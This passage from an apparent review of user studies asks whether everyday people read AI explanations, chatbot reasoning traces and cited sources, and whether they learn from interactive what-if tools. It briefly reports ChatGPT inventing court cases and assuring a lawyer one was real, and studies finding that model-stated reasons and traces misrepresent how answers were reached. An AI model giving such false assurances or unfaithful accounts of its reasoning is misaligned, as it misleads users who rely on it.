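Some researchers conclude from studies like these that everyday users ignore explanations altogether. *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) states that "Everyday users do not engage with Explainable AI", and gives this as one reason to look for other ways of giving people control over AI systems. Because this claim is about behaviour, it should rest on studies that observed whether people open, read or use explanations.

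Boulard and colleagues cite only Miller (2023) for this claim. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* is a position paper that argues for a different kind of decision support. Miller writes more cautiously that "some experimental studies" indicate that most participants "do not cognitively engage" with explainability tools. Someone can read an explanation without thinking it through. Boulard and colleagues leave out "some experimental studies", "most" and "cognitively", and refer to everyday users instead of study participants.

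Miller in turn cites four works, two of which are the studies of lenders and of meal plans described above.

| Work | What it measured or covered | Does it show that people don't engage? |
|---|---|---|
| Chromik and colleagues | Self-rated understanding, confidence and predictions, after a task of exploring explanations | No. People spent 3.8 or 9.8 minutes on them, on average, but overestimated what they had learned |
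| Eiband and colleagues | Trust, self-rated understanding and choice of meals | No. It did not measure reading, and all participants had an IT background |
| Ghai and colleagues (2021) | Ehsan and colleagues cite it for a false sense of security and too much trust | Not on that account of it, which concerns trust |
| Liao and Varshney (2021) | A survey of methods and of other people's studies | Not by itself, because it is not an experiment |

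The lenders are almost a counterexample to Miller's description, because they engaged a good deal and still misjudged how much they knew. Those who talked through what they were doing sorted the table, compared borrowers, looked for exceptions and changed one detail at a time to see what happened. The online participants fit the description better. They spent less than four minutes on the explanations and stayed confident until they saw their scores. Even so, the researchers inferred shallow thinking from the short times and high confidence, and the task didn't let anyone ignore the explanations.

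The meal-plan study supports Miller only indirectly. If people had thought carefully about the explanations, they would presumably have noticed that these were empty. But they could also have noticed and not cared, since they were planning lunch for an invented mother and had little reason to challenge the app.

Miller also describes a study of board-game players who had an AI assistant. Many of them didn't truly engage with its recommendations or explanations, but they were experts at the game, so they weren't everyday users either. He also cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Gajos and Mamykina, in which explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. Those researchers attributed this to people paying no attention to the explanations. They may well be right, but they inferred it from people's decisions, and someone who read every word and was convinced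 would have made the same decisions.

The cited work therefore supports a narrower claim, that people who look at explanations often end up too confident. The Blendle tests are much better evidence that everyday users don't look at explanations, because they measured how many users opened a reason. But they covered only one news service, and the heating study suggests that people look more when they have cause for suspicion.

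## Do people use the reasoning and sources that chatbots show?

Chatbots are probably where everyday users now see AI explanations most often, because a language model can produce reasons for almost any answer. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether a bank has to explain an automated refusal, and the answer is yes. The chatbot may offer her three kinds of support for that answer:

- a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text that the model produces before its answer
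- a justification, which the model writes afterwards if she asks "Why?"
- links to sources, such as the EU's consumer credit directive

Ana can open the directive and see for herself whether she has the right. The trace and the justification look more like explanations than the links do, because they seem to describe how the model reached its answer, but neither gives her anything outside the chatbot to check that answer against.

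### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, explains why a justification need not describe how the model produced its answer. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When Ana asks why the answer was yes, the model runs again in the same way, using the conversation as its input. The conversation includes the earlier answer but no record of the calculations behind it, so the model produces text that only resembles an account of them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in one message may improve the answer, but the reasons still don't come from inspecting the process.

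This argument shows only that the justification isn't guaranteed to match the process; they may still sometimes match. Sarkar cites one study in which models identified the inputs that mattered about as well as LIME did, but several in which models misrepresented the reasons for their output.

The danger is clearest when people use a chatbot's justification to check its answer. Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. A search of either database would have shown that the case did not exist.

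A reasoning trace is a better candidate for an explanation, because the model produces it before the answer and it can affect the answer, but it can still leave out what mattered. Suppose Ana mentions her brother's view that banks don't have to explain anything, and this changes the model's answer to no. The trace might discuss only the law. Researchers would call it unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems sensible to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve their goals.

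Recent research suggests that people can't count on reasoning traces to be faithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 in which traces did not always reflect how models reached their answers, and in which a correct trace was only loosely related to a correct answer. *Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026) cites one group that thinks traces can be faithful, depending on the task and the size of the model, and another that found they often weren't. It is hard to say how often traces are faithful, because the measures of faithfulness are themselves in doubt. Part of Sun's thesis examines whether those measures are reliable.

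*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives another reason for caution, because a trace's usefulness to a model seems to have little to do with whether it is a good explanation for a person. The researchers trained four small language models on several kinds of trace. Three of the four answered questions most accurately after training on raw traces from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that displays its full trace. Verifiably correct traces written by a program were among the least useful.

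In many products, people don't see the trace itself. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries. The text on Ana's screen could therefore be an inaccurate summary of a trace that already differs from the model's real process.

Showing people more of a model's inner workings probably wouldn't help them. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) point out that large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and that knowing what activates one artificial neuron wouldn't help a student use ChatGPT for homework. They see more promise in inspecting what goes into and comes out of the model, such as the documents that a search module finds before the model writes its answer.

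### Who reads the traces?

Raw reasoning traces can be far too long for casual reading. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller et al., 2025) cites a small model whose traces on mathematical questions averaged over 15,000 tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a 15,000-token trace would take about 47 minutes to read. Everyday questions presumably produce much shorter traces.

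Bhambri and colleagues also tested how people respond to traces. They showed 100 people from Prolific five questions about the timing of events, each with an answer and a trace. Each person saw one of four kinds of trace, with 25 people per kind.

| Kind of trace | "I understood the reasoning" (1–5) | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace from DeepSeek R1 | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
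| Summary of the raw trace | 4.55 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Justification written afterwards | 4.27 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Correct trace written by a program | 4.56 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

People found the raw traces by far the most demanding and frustrating. But these are opinions, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone understood the reasoning. Felder and colleagues tested this with 18 people from a wide range of backgrounds. Participants described a model's approach more accurately and with less effort when they saw an interactive diagram instead of the raw text.

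Even when a trace is easy to follow, people may not do much with it. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a display called Hippo that breaks a trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit or delete any part of the tree before the model writes its final answer. Hippo also sometimes pauses to ask for information, such as the user's budget for a trip. Sixteen people used both Hippo and an editable plain-text version to get advice on dilemmas such as whether to take over the finances of parents whose minds are failing.

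Participants felt more in control with Hippo, rating it 5.75 out of 7 compared with 4.19 for the plain text. They also found its reasoning easier to understand. But they rarely edited the tree unless Hippo prompted them for input. One said there was nothing to change because the content "made a lot of sense". With the plain text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. All 16 responded to Hippo's prompts, so asking people a specific question seems to work better than giving them a long text they can edit.

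The participants also described their usual habits. All of them used chatbots more than once a week, but nine rarely looked at the reasoning and two never did. Two looked about half the time, two usually looked and one always did. In a survey for the 2026 paper *When the Chain Breaks*, eight of nine people said they reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often, but the researchers had chosen people with a lot of experience of reasoning models. Both samples are tiny and rely on self-reports, so neither shows how many everyday users read traces.

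Technical knowledge doesn't necessarily make people read an AI's traces. Catalan and colleagues surveyed 36 software engineers and engineering students about the traces of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. Participants often complained about the length, and one admitted getting "too lazy to read everything". Participants went back to the trace when the agent made a mistake. Engineers often discover a mistake when the program fails, but Ana would get no such signal if the chatbot misinformed her about the law.

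### What visible reasoning does to trust

People can respond to reasoning without examining it. For *Watching AI Think* (2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues had 234 people describe two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about difficult feelings. Before the chatbot gave its advice, some of them saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds, with text that promised either empathy or expert knowledge, depending on the group. The panel did not show how the chatbot arrived at its advice, because the researchers generated the panel's text with a separate prompt and used one advice prompt for all participants.

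The panels still changed what people thought of the chatbot. People who saw the empathetic panel rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 for those who saw no panel. The expert panel raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. One person took the expert panel as confirmation that the information came from reliable sources, although the panel contained only a statement of good intentions.

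The extra five-second wait may explain part of the difference. The group without a panel apparently didn't have it, and some people who did wait thought the chatbot was taking their problem seriously. Even so, this study provides stronger evidence than the small meal-planning study did that reasons can raise trust without explaining anything.

Higher trust does no harm if people can still tell when the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues tested whether they can, using 125 high-school graduates and problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers chose problems that participants probably couldn't solve themselves, so that participants would have to rely on whatever came with the answer.

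| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Justification written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures fit this for justifications but not for traces. People who saw the raw trace accepted more right answers than people who saw neither, and nearly the same number of wrong ones, so if anything, the trace helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

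These results are uncertain because each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements by 25 people. Differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Every difference in the column for wrong answers is that small, including the apparent advantage of seeing arguments on both sides.

The participants were also poor judges of which text described the AI's reasoning. In 83% of cases, they said that the justification had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace. But a different model wrote the justification after DeepSeek R1 had answered. People seem to have rated how clear the text was, which is little evidence of where the answer came from.

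*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. The researchers presented reasoning in six formats to 50 people and planted errors in some of it. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check. The examples averaged about four steps, so they were much easier to inspect than a raw trace.

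### When the sources are one click away

Source links avoid the problem of faithfulness. Sarkar slightly overstates this by calling them true explanations, because a chatbot can link to a page that it didn't get its answer from. But if the directive gives Ana the right to an explanation, it doesn't matter to her how the chatbot reached its answer. If the chatbot has invented the source, she will find out when she tries to open it.

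In one recent experiment, almost everyone looked at the sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people recruited through Prolific to act as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, such as one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build, participants saw an AI's verdict and its degree of certainty. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The two documents behind the verdict were on the same page, in boxes that opened with a click. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

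The task gave people many reasons to check. Their only job was to decide whether to rely on the AI, and they had up to five minutes for each claim. The only two documents opened on the same page, and Warren and colleagues had told participants to regard them as reasonably reliable. The AI was wrong about half of the claims and often displayed low certainty. The researchers had also excluded 22 people who failed more than one attention or memory check. In early trials, people became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to draw their attention back to it.

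Written explanations led people to check less. Of the people who got only a verdict and a percentage, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also got an explanation. The cost-benefit account would predict this if people felt the explanation had already given them what they needed. People used the AI's wrong verdicts about as often with an explanation as without one, so the reduced checking did no visible harm.

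Overall, participants used 73.4% of the AI's right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, so they could often tell the difference. The documents may well be the reason, but every group had them, so the experiment couldn't measure how much they helped. People said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, which is high but well below how often they opened it.

### When the sources are on another website

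People check much less when they have to follow a link. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an AI's answer to each question, and half the answers were wrong. Four of the eight answers each came with three links to real websites. Participants clicked at least one link for only 22% to 28% of those answers, depending on whether the answer was right and whether it included an explanation.

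Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. Judging by the figures, the other 119 clicked links in an average of about 2.7 of their four answers with links. It seems that most participants didn't check, while the rest checked most of the time.

Links still improved the results. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, 31.8% of participants answered correctly with links and 21.8% without them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of good sources may have made the difference. But the participants who clicked could account for the whole gain. About 28% clicked in this situation, so a little over a third of them finding the right answer on the website, when they would otherwise have got it wrong, would be enough to produce the 10-point difference.

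When no links were shown, an explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI both when it was right (78.2%, compared with 67.2% without one) and when it was wrong (82.8%, compared with 78.2%).

| Setting | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, documents on the page | 99% | People who opened at least one document | 208 participants |
| Fact-checking, documents on the page | 64% | People who opened both documents for every claim | 208 participants |
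| Yes-or-no questions, links to websites | 39% | People who clicked at least one link | 308 participants |
| Yes-or-no questions, links to websites | 22–28% | Answers for which someone clicked a link | Answers with links |
| Google searches, March 2025 | About 1% | Visits that led straight to a cited source | Visits to pages with an AI summary |

The first and third rows are the most comparable because both count people who checked at least once. The gap between them is large, but distance to the source may not be the only cause. Fact-checkers are supposed to check, and people may care less about a trivia question than about a claim they are about to publish. But the stakes can't fully explain the gap, because Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people clicked links only about 7% of the time even though the questions were about health.

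### Sources in everyday searches

The last row of the table comes from ordinary browsing. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web use of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-generated summary that Google puts at the top of many results pages. They clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of their visits to these pages. The panel made about 91,000 visits to Google results pages, so if Overviews appeared on 18% of those visits, they clicked a cited source about 160 times in total that month.

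People probably check summaries more often than the 1% figure suggests. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary, and only if the source was the next page the person visited. On a phone, the sources may not appear until the user taps "Show more". People also clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, and some of them may have wanted to verify the summary.

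But the summaries don't seem to have prompted many people to look for confirmation. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary, nearly twice as often as on pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Both differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the search and for differences between people, although other differences between the searches could still contribute.

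These appear to be the newest figures from real use, though they are now 20 months old. *User First Intelligence*, a November 2026 paper on search analytics, still gives the 1% figure. That figure is a share of all visits, so it combines searches where people have little reason to open a source, such as looking up a shop's opening hours, with searches where they have a good reason, such as asking about a drug interaction. The published figures don't separate the two.

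Thorough checking would also take a long time. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. Citations averaged 7 to 15 sources per answer, depending on the tool. At one minute per source, checking an average answer would take 7 to 15 minutes. Some of the sources may also be AI-generated, and these could repeat a chatbot's mistake instead of exposing it. A detector classed about 16% of the sources as AI-generated, but such detectors make errors, so the true share could be higher or lower.

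### Asking a chatbot why

No company or researcher seems to have published how often people ask a chatbot to justify an answer. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who let participants write a follow-up question after each answer or say that they were satisfied. Participants never got a reply, and their questions could be about anything, so the results show only how often people wanted to know more after an answer.

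When the AI gave only an answer, people wrote a follow-up question 71.4% of the time if the answer was right and 65.3% if it was wrong. When it added an explanation but no links, the figures fell to 28.2% and 27.6%, so the explanations satisfied people's curiosity about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. When it added links but no explanation, people wrote a question after 34.4% of right answers and 47.1% of wrong ones.

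## Do people learn more by trying things out than by reading explanations?

People can experiment with an AI system instead of asking it for its reasons. A playground is an interface made for this. The user changes an input, sees how the output changes, guesses the rule behind it and tests the guess with another change.

The evidence is mixed on whether people learn more by trying things out than by reading explanations. In the most favourable study, people who could change the inputs to an admissions algorithm understood it better than people who couldn't, but they also spent much longer on it. In other studies, people liked being able to explore but didn't learn more, or didn't make better decisions.

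### Three trials of one loan

Suppose the bank gives Ana a playground with her refusal. The playground has a box for each input and shows the estimated chance that she will repay. She starts from her own figures and runs three trials.

| Trial | Debt elsewhere | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her application | €9,000 | 2 | 71% |
| Less debt | €4,000 | 2 | 80% |
| Clean record | €9,000 | 0 | 82% |
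| Both changes | €4,000 | 0 | 84% |

Lowering the debt adds 9 points, so Ana guesses that owing €5,000 less is worth 9 points. Clearing her record adds 11. If both guesses are right, making both changes should give:

71 + 9 + 11 = 91

But the score is only 84%. The two inputs interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In this invented model, debt lowers the score mainly for people who have missed payments. For someone with a clean record, owing €5,000 less adds only 2 points.

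If Ana had stopped before trying both changes together, she would have had a wrong rule that fitted everything she had seen. Suppose a friend with a clean record scores 75% and asks Ana for advice. The friend could reach 84% by paying off €5,000, according to Ana's rule. But she might reach only 77%, and the bank would refuse her again.

The clean-record trial is the most useful to Ana because the late payments aren't hers. She learns from it that she would have got the loan if not for the bank's mistake. The feature importance list showed that late payments lowered her score by nine points, but that figure was relative to an average applicant, so she couldn't use it to work out exactly what she would have scored with a clean record.

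A playground, like a counterfactual explanation, can mislead people by changing one input and leaving the rest the same. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) presents a tool for non-experts that uses a causal model, a map of which inputs affect which others. If Ana entered the salary of a new job, a playground with such a model could reset her eight years in her current job to zero.

### What people can change

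Ana's playground is a what-if tool. "Interactive explanation" is a looser term. In a prompt playground, users change the instruction given to a generative model.

| Kind | What a person can change | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| What-if tool | The details of a case, such as debt or income | The new output |
| Interactive explanation | Often only how much detail appears, sometimes the details of the case | More text, a simpler chart or a new output |
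| Prompt playground | The wording of an instruction and any examples in it | New text or a new image |

People without technical training have questions that a what-if tool could answer. *Outcome-Explorer* reports interviews with ten people who had used online services such as credit card approval. They wanted to know how to get a better decision, and eight had wondered why a friend got a different one. With a what-if tool, they could enter the friend's details and look for what made the decision different.

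But existing tools may be too technical for everyday users. *Gamifying XAI* (You and Zhao, 2024) reports that the makers of the What-If Tool first aimed it at a broad audience that included journalists and activists, but testing showed that people needed technical skills to explore it effectively.

Many interactive explanations don't let people experiment. The interactive version in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) was a flowchart with buttons that opened written descriptions. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people discussed a fixed explanation with a chatbot. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveyed 53 publications from before June 2022. It classed 24 of the interfaces as interactive, but only six of those as letting people manipulate or explore anything.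 So a finding that interactivity helps may only mean that people like being able to click for more text.

Prompt playgrounds are probably the kind everyday users know best, since any chatbot can serve as one. *How to Prompt?* (2022), by Dang, Mecke and colleagues, is an early statement of the idea. It describes prompting as a promising way for people to give a generative model a new task by writing it down, and sketches interfaces for creative writing.

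Trying out prompts has a difficulty that Ana's playground doesn't, because a generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a chatbot writes a suitably polite complaint letter half the time with either of two prompts. Someone who tries each prompt once has a 25% chance of seeing the first fail and the second succeed, and would conclude that the second wording was better. She would have to run both prompts several times to find out that they work equally well.

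### Learning an admissions rule

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, provide the strongest support for playgrounds. They trained a model to sort applicants for a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept, and asked 199 people from Mechanical Turk to work out how it decided. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

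Some participants could change any of an applicant's 15 attributes, such as test scores, and see the resulting decision. Others could only scroll through fixed profiles. Some people in each condition also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision, making four groups. A fifth group got only a list of the attributes. Everyone answered 12 questions, such as which of two higher test scores would help an applicant more.

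| What people had | Right answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Changeable profile | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Changeable profile and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people who could change the inputs answered about two more questions correctly and took 4.75 minutes longer. These figures seem to come from a comparison that combined the list-only group with the people who had fixed profiles. Compared with fixed profiles alone, a changeable profile added about 1.8 correct answers and 4.2 minutes.

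The extra time could account for much of the benefit. In all four groups with an interface, people got between 0.4 and 0.5 more answers right for each minute they spent beyond the list-only group's time. Experimenting was no more efficient than looking at profiles or a chart, but people did it for longer. Participants could take as long as they liked, so we can't tell how the groups would have compared if everyone had spent the same amount of time. If a playground gets people to spend longer on a decision that matters to them, that is also a benefit.

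The conditions also suited experimenting. Participants received $2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for right answers. The researchers say participants spent the time "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", so some people may have looked up answers by entering the profile in the question. And the model was linear, so each attribute had the same effect on the underlying score whatever the others were, and nobody could make Ana's mistake.

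Other models may be much harder to learn by trying things out. The lenders in the study by Chromik and colleagues could also invent borrowers but did little better than guessing, though on a different test.

The admissions experiment also didn't include a well-written explanation of the rule. A paragraph stating which attributes counted most might have taught people as much in less time. The experiment shows that people learn more by changing profiles than by looking at fixed ones, but it didn't test whether they learn more that way than by reading an explanation.

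### When reading did as well

A doctoral thesis on explanations for non-experts, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (Bove, 2023), comes closer to that comparison. Bove had 80 people in a Paris laboratory advise a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. Everyone saw cards showing how each of her details raised or lowered the price.

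Some versions let people explore by re-sorting the cards and opening a page that showed what the price would have been with, for example, a different car. Some versions had extra text about how the system set prices and why each detail mattered. A quarter of participants had both additions and a quarter had neither.

People who could explore got 14.68 out of 22 questions right, compared with 15.13 for people who couldn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who had the extra text got 15.49, compared with 14.34 without it, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Both additions made people more satisfied. Bove reports in the thesis's abstract that exploration improved "intelligibility", but uses that word for understanding and satisfaction together, and only satisfaction rose.

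Bove notes that this is roughly the reverse of the admissions result and suggests that people expect insurers to be secretive, so any openness pleases them. That might explain the satisfaction, but the difference in learning may come from the questions each study asked. Bove asked whether statements were true, such as whether a certain detail had raised the price, and the cards already showed the answer. Cheng and colleagues asked people to predict decisions about applicants, and changing profiles is good practice for that. If so, a playground is more useful for predicting the decision in a new case than for understanding why one decision turned out as it did.

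You and Zhao tested a more elaborate way of exploring on ten people with limited technical backgrounds. The participants explored a map that placed pictures close together if an image classifier treated them as similar. For five participants, the map was also a game in which they could talk to the pictures. A language model gave each picture a personality, such as shy or irritable. The other five had the same map and a written tutorial.

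On questions about AI concepts, the game players improved from 68% to 97.5% and the tutorial readers from 60% to 92.5%. With five people in each group and both final scores near full marks, the study had little chance of detecting an advantage for either. Both groups could explore the map, so the study tested the value of the conversations, not of exploring. Some players enjoyed the conversations, but others found that having to talk to the pictures interrupted their work. One player noticed that the pictures sometimes gave wrong answers about familiar topics, which is a serious problem in a teaching tool for beginners.

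### Understanding the model without deciding better

People who have learned how a model responds may still not know when to follow it. For example, a playground can show them that an older defendant would get a lower risk score, but not whether the defendant they are judging will reoffend.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people make better decisions when they can change the details of a case and see how the AI's prediction changes. In large randomised experiments, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Those who could do this were more likely to find the AI's help useful in the reoffending tasks, but their decisions were not reliably more accurate.

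The researchers then looked at which details people thought important for predicting reoffending. People with the interactive version were more likely to fixate on age and race, and less likely to identify the details that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations might reinforce people's existing biases.

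That could happen if people mainly test what they already suspect. Someone who changes only a defendant's age will probably see the prediction change, and may conclude that age is decisive. Unless she also changes the number of previous convictions, she won't discover that it affects the prediction more. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers inferred the reinforcement from people's answers.

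Like the earlier experiments on strangers' cases, these don't show whether a playground would help someone like Ana, who knows her own case.

### Getting people to start

People can learn from an interactive explanation only if they use it, and even paid participants often don't. In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021) asked 170 people to choose a hotel from a list of recommendations. Half of them could click through to more detail, such as what guests had written about the rooms. Of those 85 people, 41 (48%) did so at least once.

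That figure probably overstates how many people would use a playground at home. The researchers told participants to open the basic explanation and explore the information, though they didn't tell them to use the extra options. They also excluded people who hadn't really interacted with the system. And the options only revealed more information, so using them took less thought than choosing an input to change.

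People were far more likely to click to see what guests had reported about a feature when the explanation was a table (56%) than when it was text (3.7%). People who had the extra options also rated the explanations higher, at 4.17 out of 5 compared with 3.92, although just over half never used the options. Some may have liked simply having the choice.

In Bove's insurance study, nine of the 91 people recruited answered the questions without interacting with the interface. Bove excluded them from the results, which is reasonable for a test of the interface, but a company that put the same interface on its website would have to count people like them.

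Experimenting also takes longer than reading. The people who could change the admissions profiles took ten minutes or more, including the time spent answering questions. Few people would spend that long finding out why an app suggested a film, but it would be reasonable to do so for a refused loan of €12,000.

### Clicks are not understanding

A recent study suggests that companies would learn little from judging a playground by how much people click on it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard called FairAware, which shows whether an algorithm that recommends jobs treats groups of people equally. Seventy people without technical backgrounds used it, half of them human resources staff and half job seekers.

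The dashboard measured fairness in four ways and combined the results into an overall score. An experiment page let people change the age ranges or give one measure more weight, which immediately changed the overall score. The algorithm's recommendations stayed the same, so people were experimenting only with how the system was judged.

The number of clicks and hovers was unrelated to how well people understood the dashboard. Verheyden and colleagues point out that someone may hover over a number out of curiosity or because they are lost. Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they had chosen, such as age. The time they spent was the only significant predictor of success. As in the admissions experiment, how long people spend may matter more than what they do, although careful people may both take longer and do better.

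People could find the disadvantaged group without understanding the measures, because the dashboard showed at a glance which group scored worst. Their median score on a test of understanding rose only from 39.6% to 43.2% after they used the dashboard. They took the same test twice and there was no comparison group, so practice could explain some of that small gain.

Fourteen people named the experiment page as one of the most helpful parts, and 11 named it as the least helpful, generally because they hadn't yet had time to absorb the basics. Twenty-eight praised the page of written explanations, and many went back to it when they got confused. For these users, experimenting complemented reading but had to come after it.

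### What people try

People who do experiment may choose trials that can't reveal the rule. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues showed 24 people mock-ups of an AI that identifies birds. In one version, people could edit the bird in the picture and see how the AI's answer and explanation changed. They had six menus with two options each, such as a red or blue wing, so they could make 64 different birds.

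Half of the participants found this overwhelming, and 11 struggled to separate the effects of edits that depended on one another. In 61 of 72 sessions, people coped by making one edit and reversing it before trying another. This is a sensible way to find the effect of each feature, but it covers only seven of the 64 birds (the original and six with a single change). It can't reveal interactions between features because it never changes two together. Testing every pair as well would take another 15 trials, and participants had about two minutes.

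Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that designers consider limiting people to one edit at a time. This would make the effect of each edit clearer, but it would also prevent the trial that corrected Ana's rule. It might be better to start with single edits and offer combinations afterwards.

Of the 24 participants, six used editing to clear up a misunderstanding of the original explanation, and 20 found it useful for understanding the AI's reasoning more broadly. However, all of them had academic or research affiliations, and some were experts in machine learning or birds. Those who knew little about either subject were especially likely to find the edits confusing, so everyday users would probably struggle more.

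How well a playground works also depends on the inputs. A loan form suits one because it has a few inputs that applicants understand. A video recommender may draw on thousands of past views, and changing one of them might do nothing visible. People can also easily change some inputs on the screen that they can't change in real life. Bove's insurance interface dealt with this by letting people put the details they could act on, such as their level of cover, ahead of those they couldn't, such as the date they got their driving licence.

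### Choosing better trials

Designers can answer several of these objections by choosing some of the trials. The bank could give Ana three buttons: "No late payments", "€4,000 of debt" and "Both". She wouldn't have to think of a good trial, and since the bank knows its model, it could include the combination she would otherwise get wrong.

A second experiment by Bove offers some support for this. In it, 109 people received an explanation of why a bank had refused a loan to an invented freelance designer. One group saw a single counterfactual example, and the others saw several. Each example was in effect a trial that the system had already run. People who saw one example answered 4.16 out of seven questions correctly on average, and those who saw several answered 5.14.

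However, fifteen of those who saw several examples mistakenly thought they could combine changes from different ones. One suggested that the designer borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, although each change came from a separate example. A button marked "Both" would at least show Ana the effect of combining changes.

One of the groups given several examples also got help comparing them, including filters and labels showing how feasible each change was. The help didn't improve their scores (9.66 out of 14, compared with 9.78 without it). But when people described in their own words which examples they would choose, ten people with the help picked the most feasible ones, compared with four without it. So guidance may help people choose what to do even if it doesn't help them understand the model.

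Suggested questions are a lighter form of guidance. *Information That Matters* (2024) found that these questions led people new to AI towards parts of a system they hadn't explored. People still had blind spots, however, and could misjudge how much they understood.

Immediate feedback matters most when a change has no visible effect. One person testing an early version of the admissions tool couldn't tell whether it had registered a change, so Cheng and colleagues made it show a loading animation and refresh the decision after every change, even if the decision stayed the same. Showing a score would be more informative. If Ana's changes raised her score from 71% to 79%, a playground that showed only the decision would show "refused" both times, and she might conclude that her changes had made no difference.

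People also need feedback on their guesses. Verheyden and colleagues propose short questions within the tool, such as whether a change would raise or lower the fairness score, but they haven't tested this idea. Ana's playground could ask her to predict the score before she presses "Both". She would say 91%, see 84% and know that her rule was wrong. This could guard against the overconfidence that Chromik and colleagues found.

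None of this helps people who don't open the playground. For them, Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a good static explanation, which requires no interaction. The bank could run Ana's most useful trial itself and print the result in the refusal letter: "Without the two late payments on your record, your score would have been 82% and we would have lent."

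## Can people steer an AI system they do not understand?

A playground shows people how a system responds without changing it. Steering changes what the system does next, as when someone tells a video service to stop recommending a channel. To steer well, people need operational understanding, which means knowing how to get a system to do what they want even without knowing how it works inside, as most drivers do with their cars.

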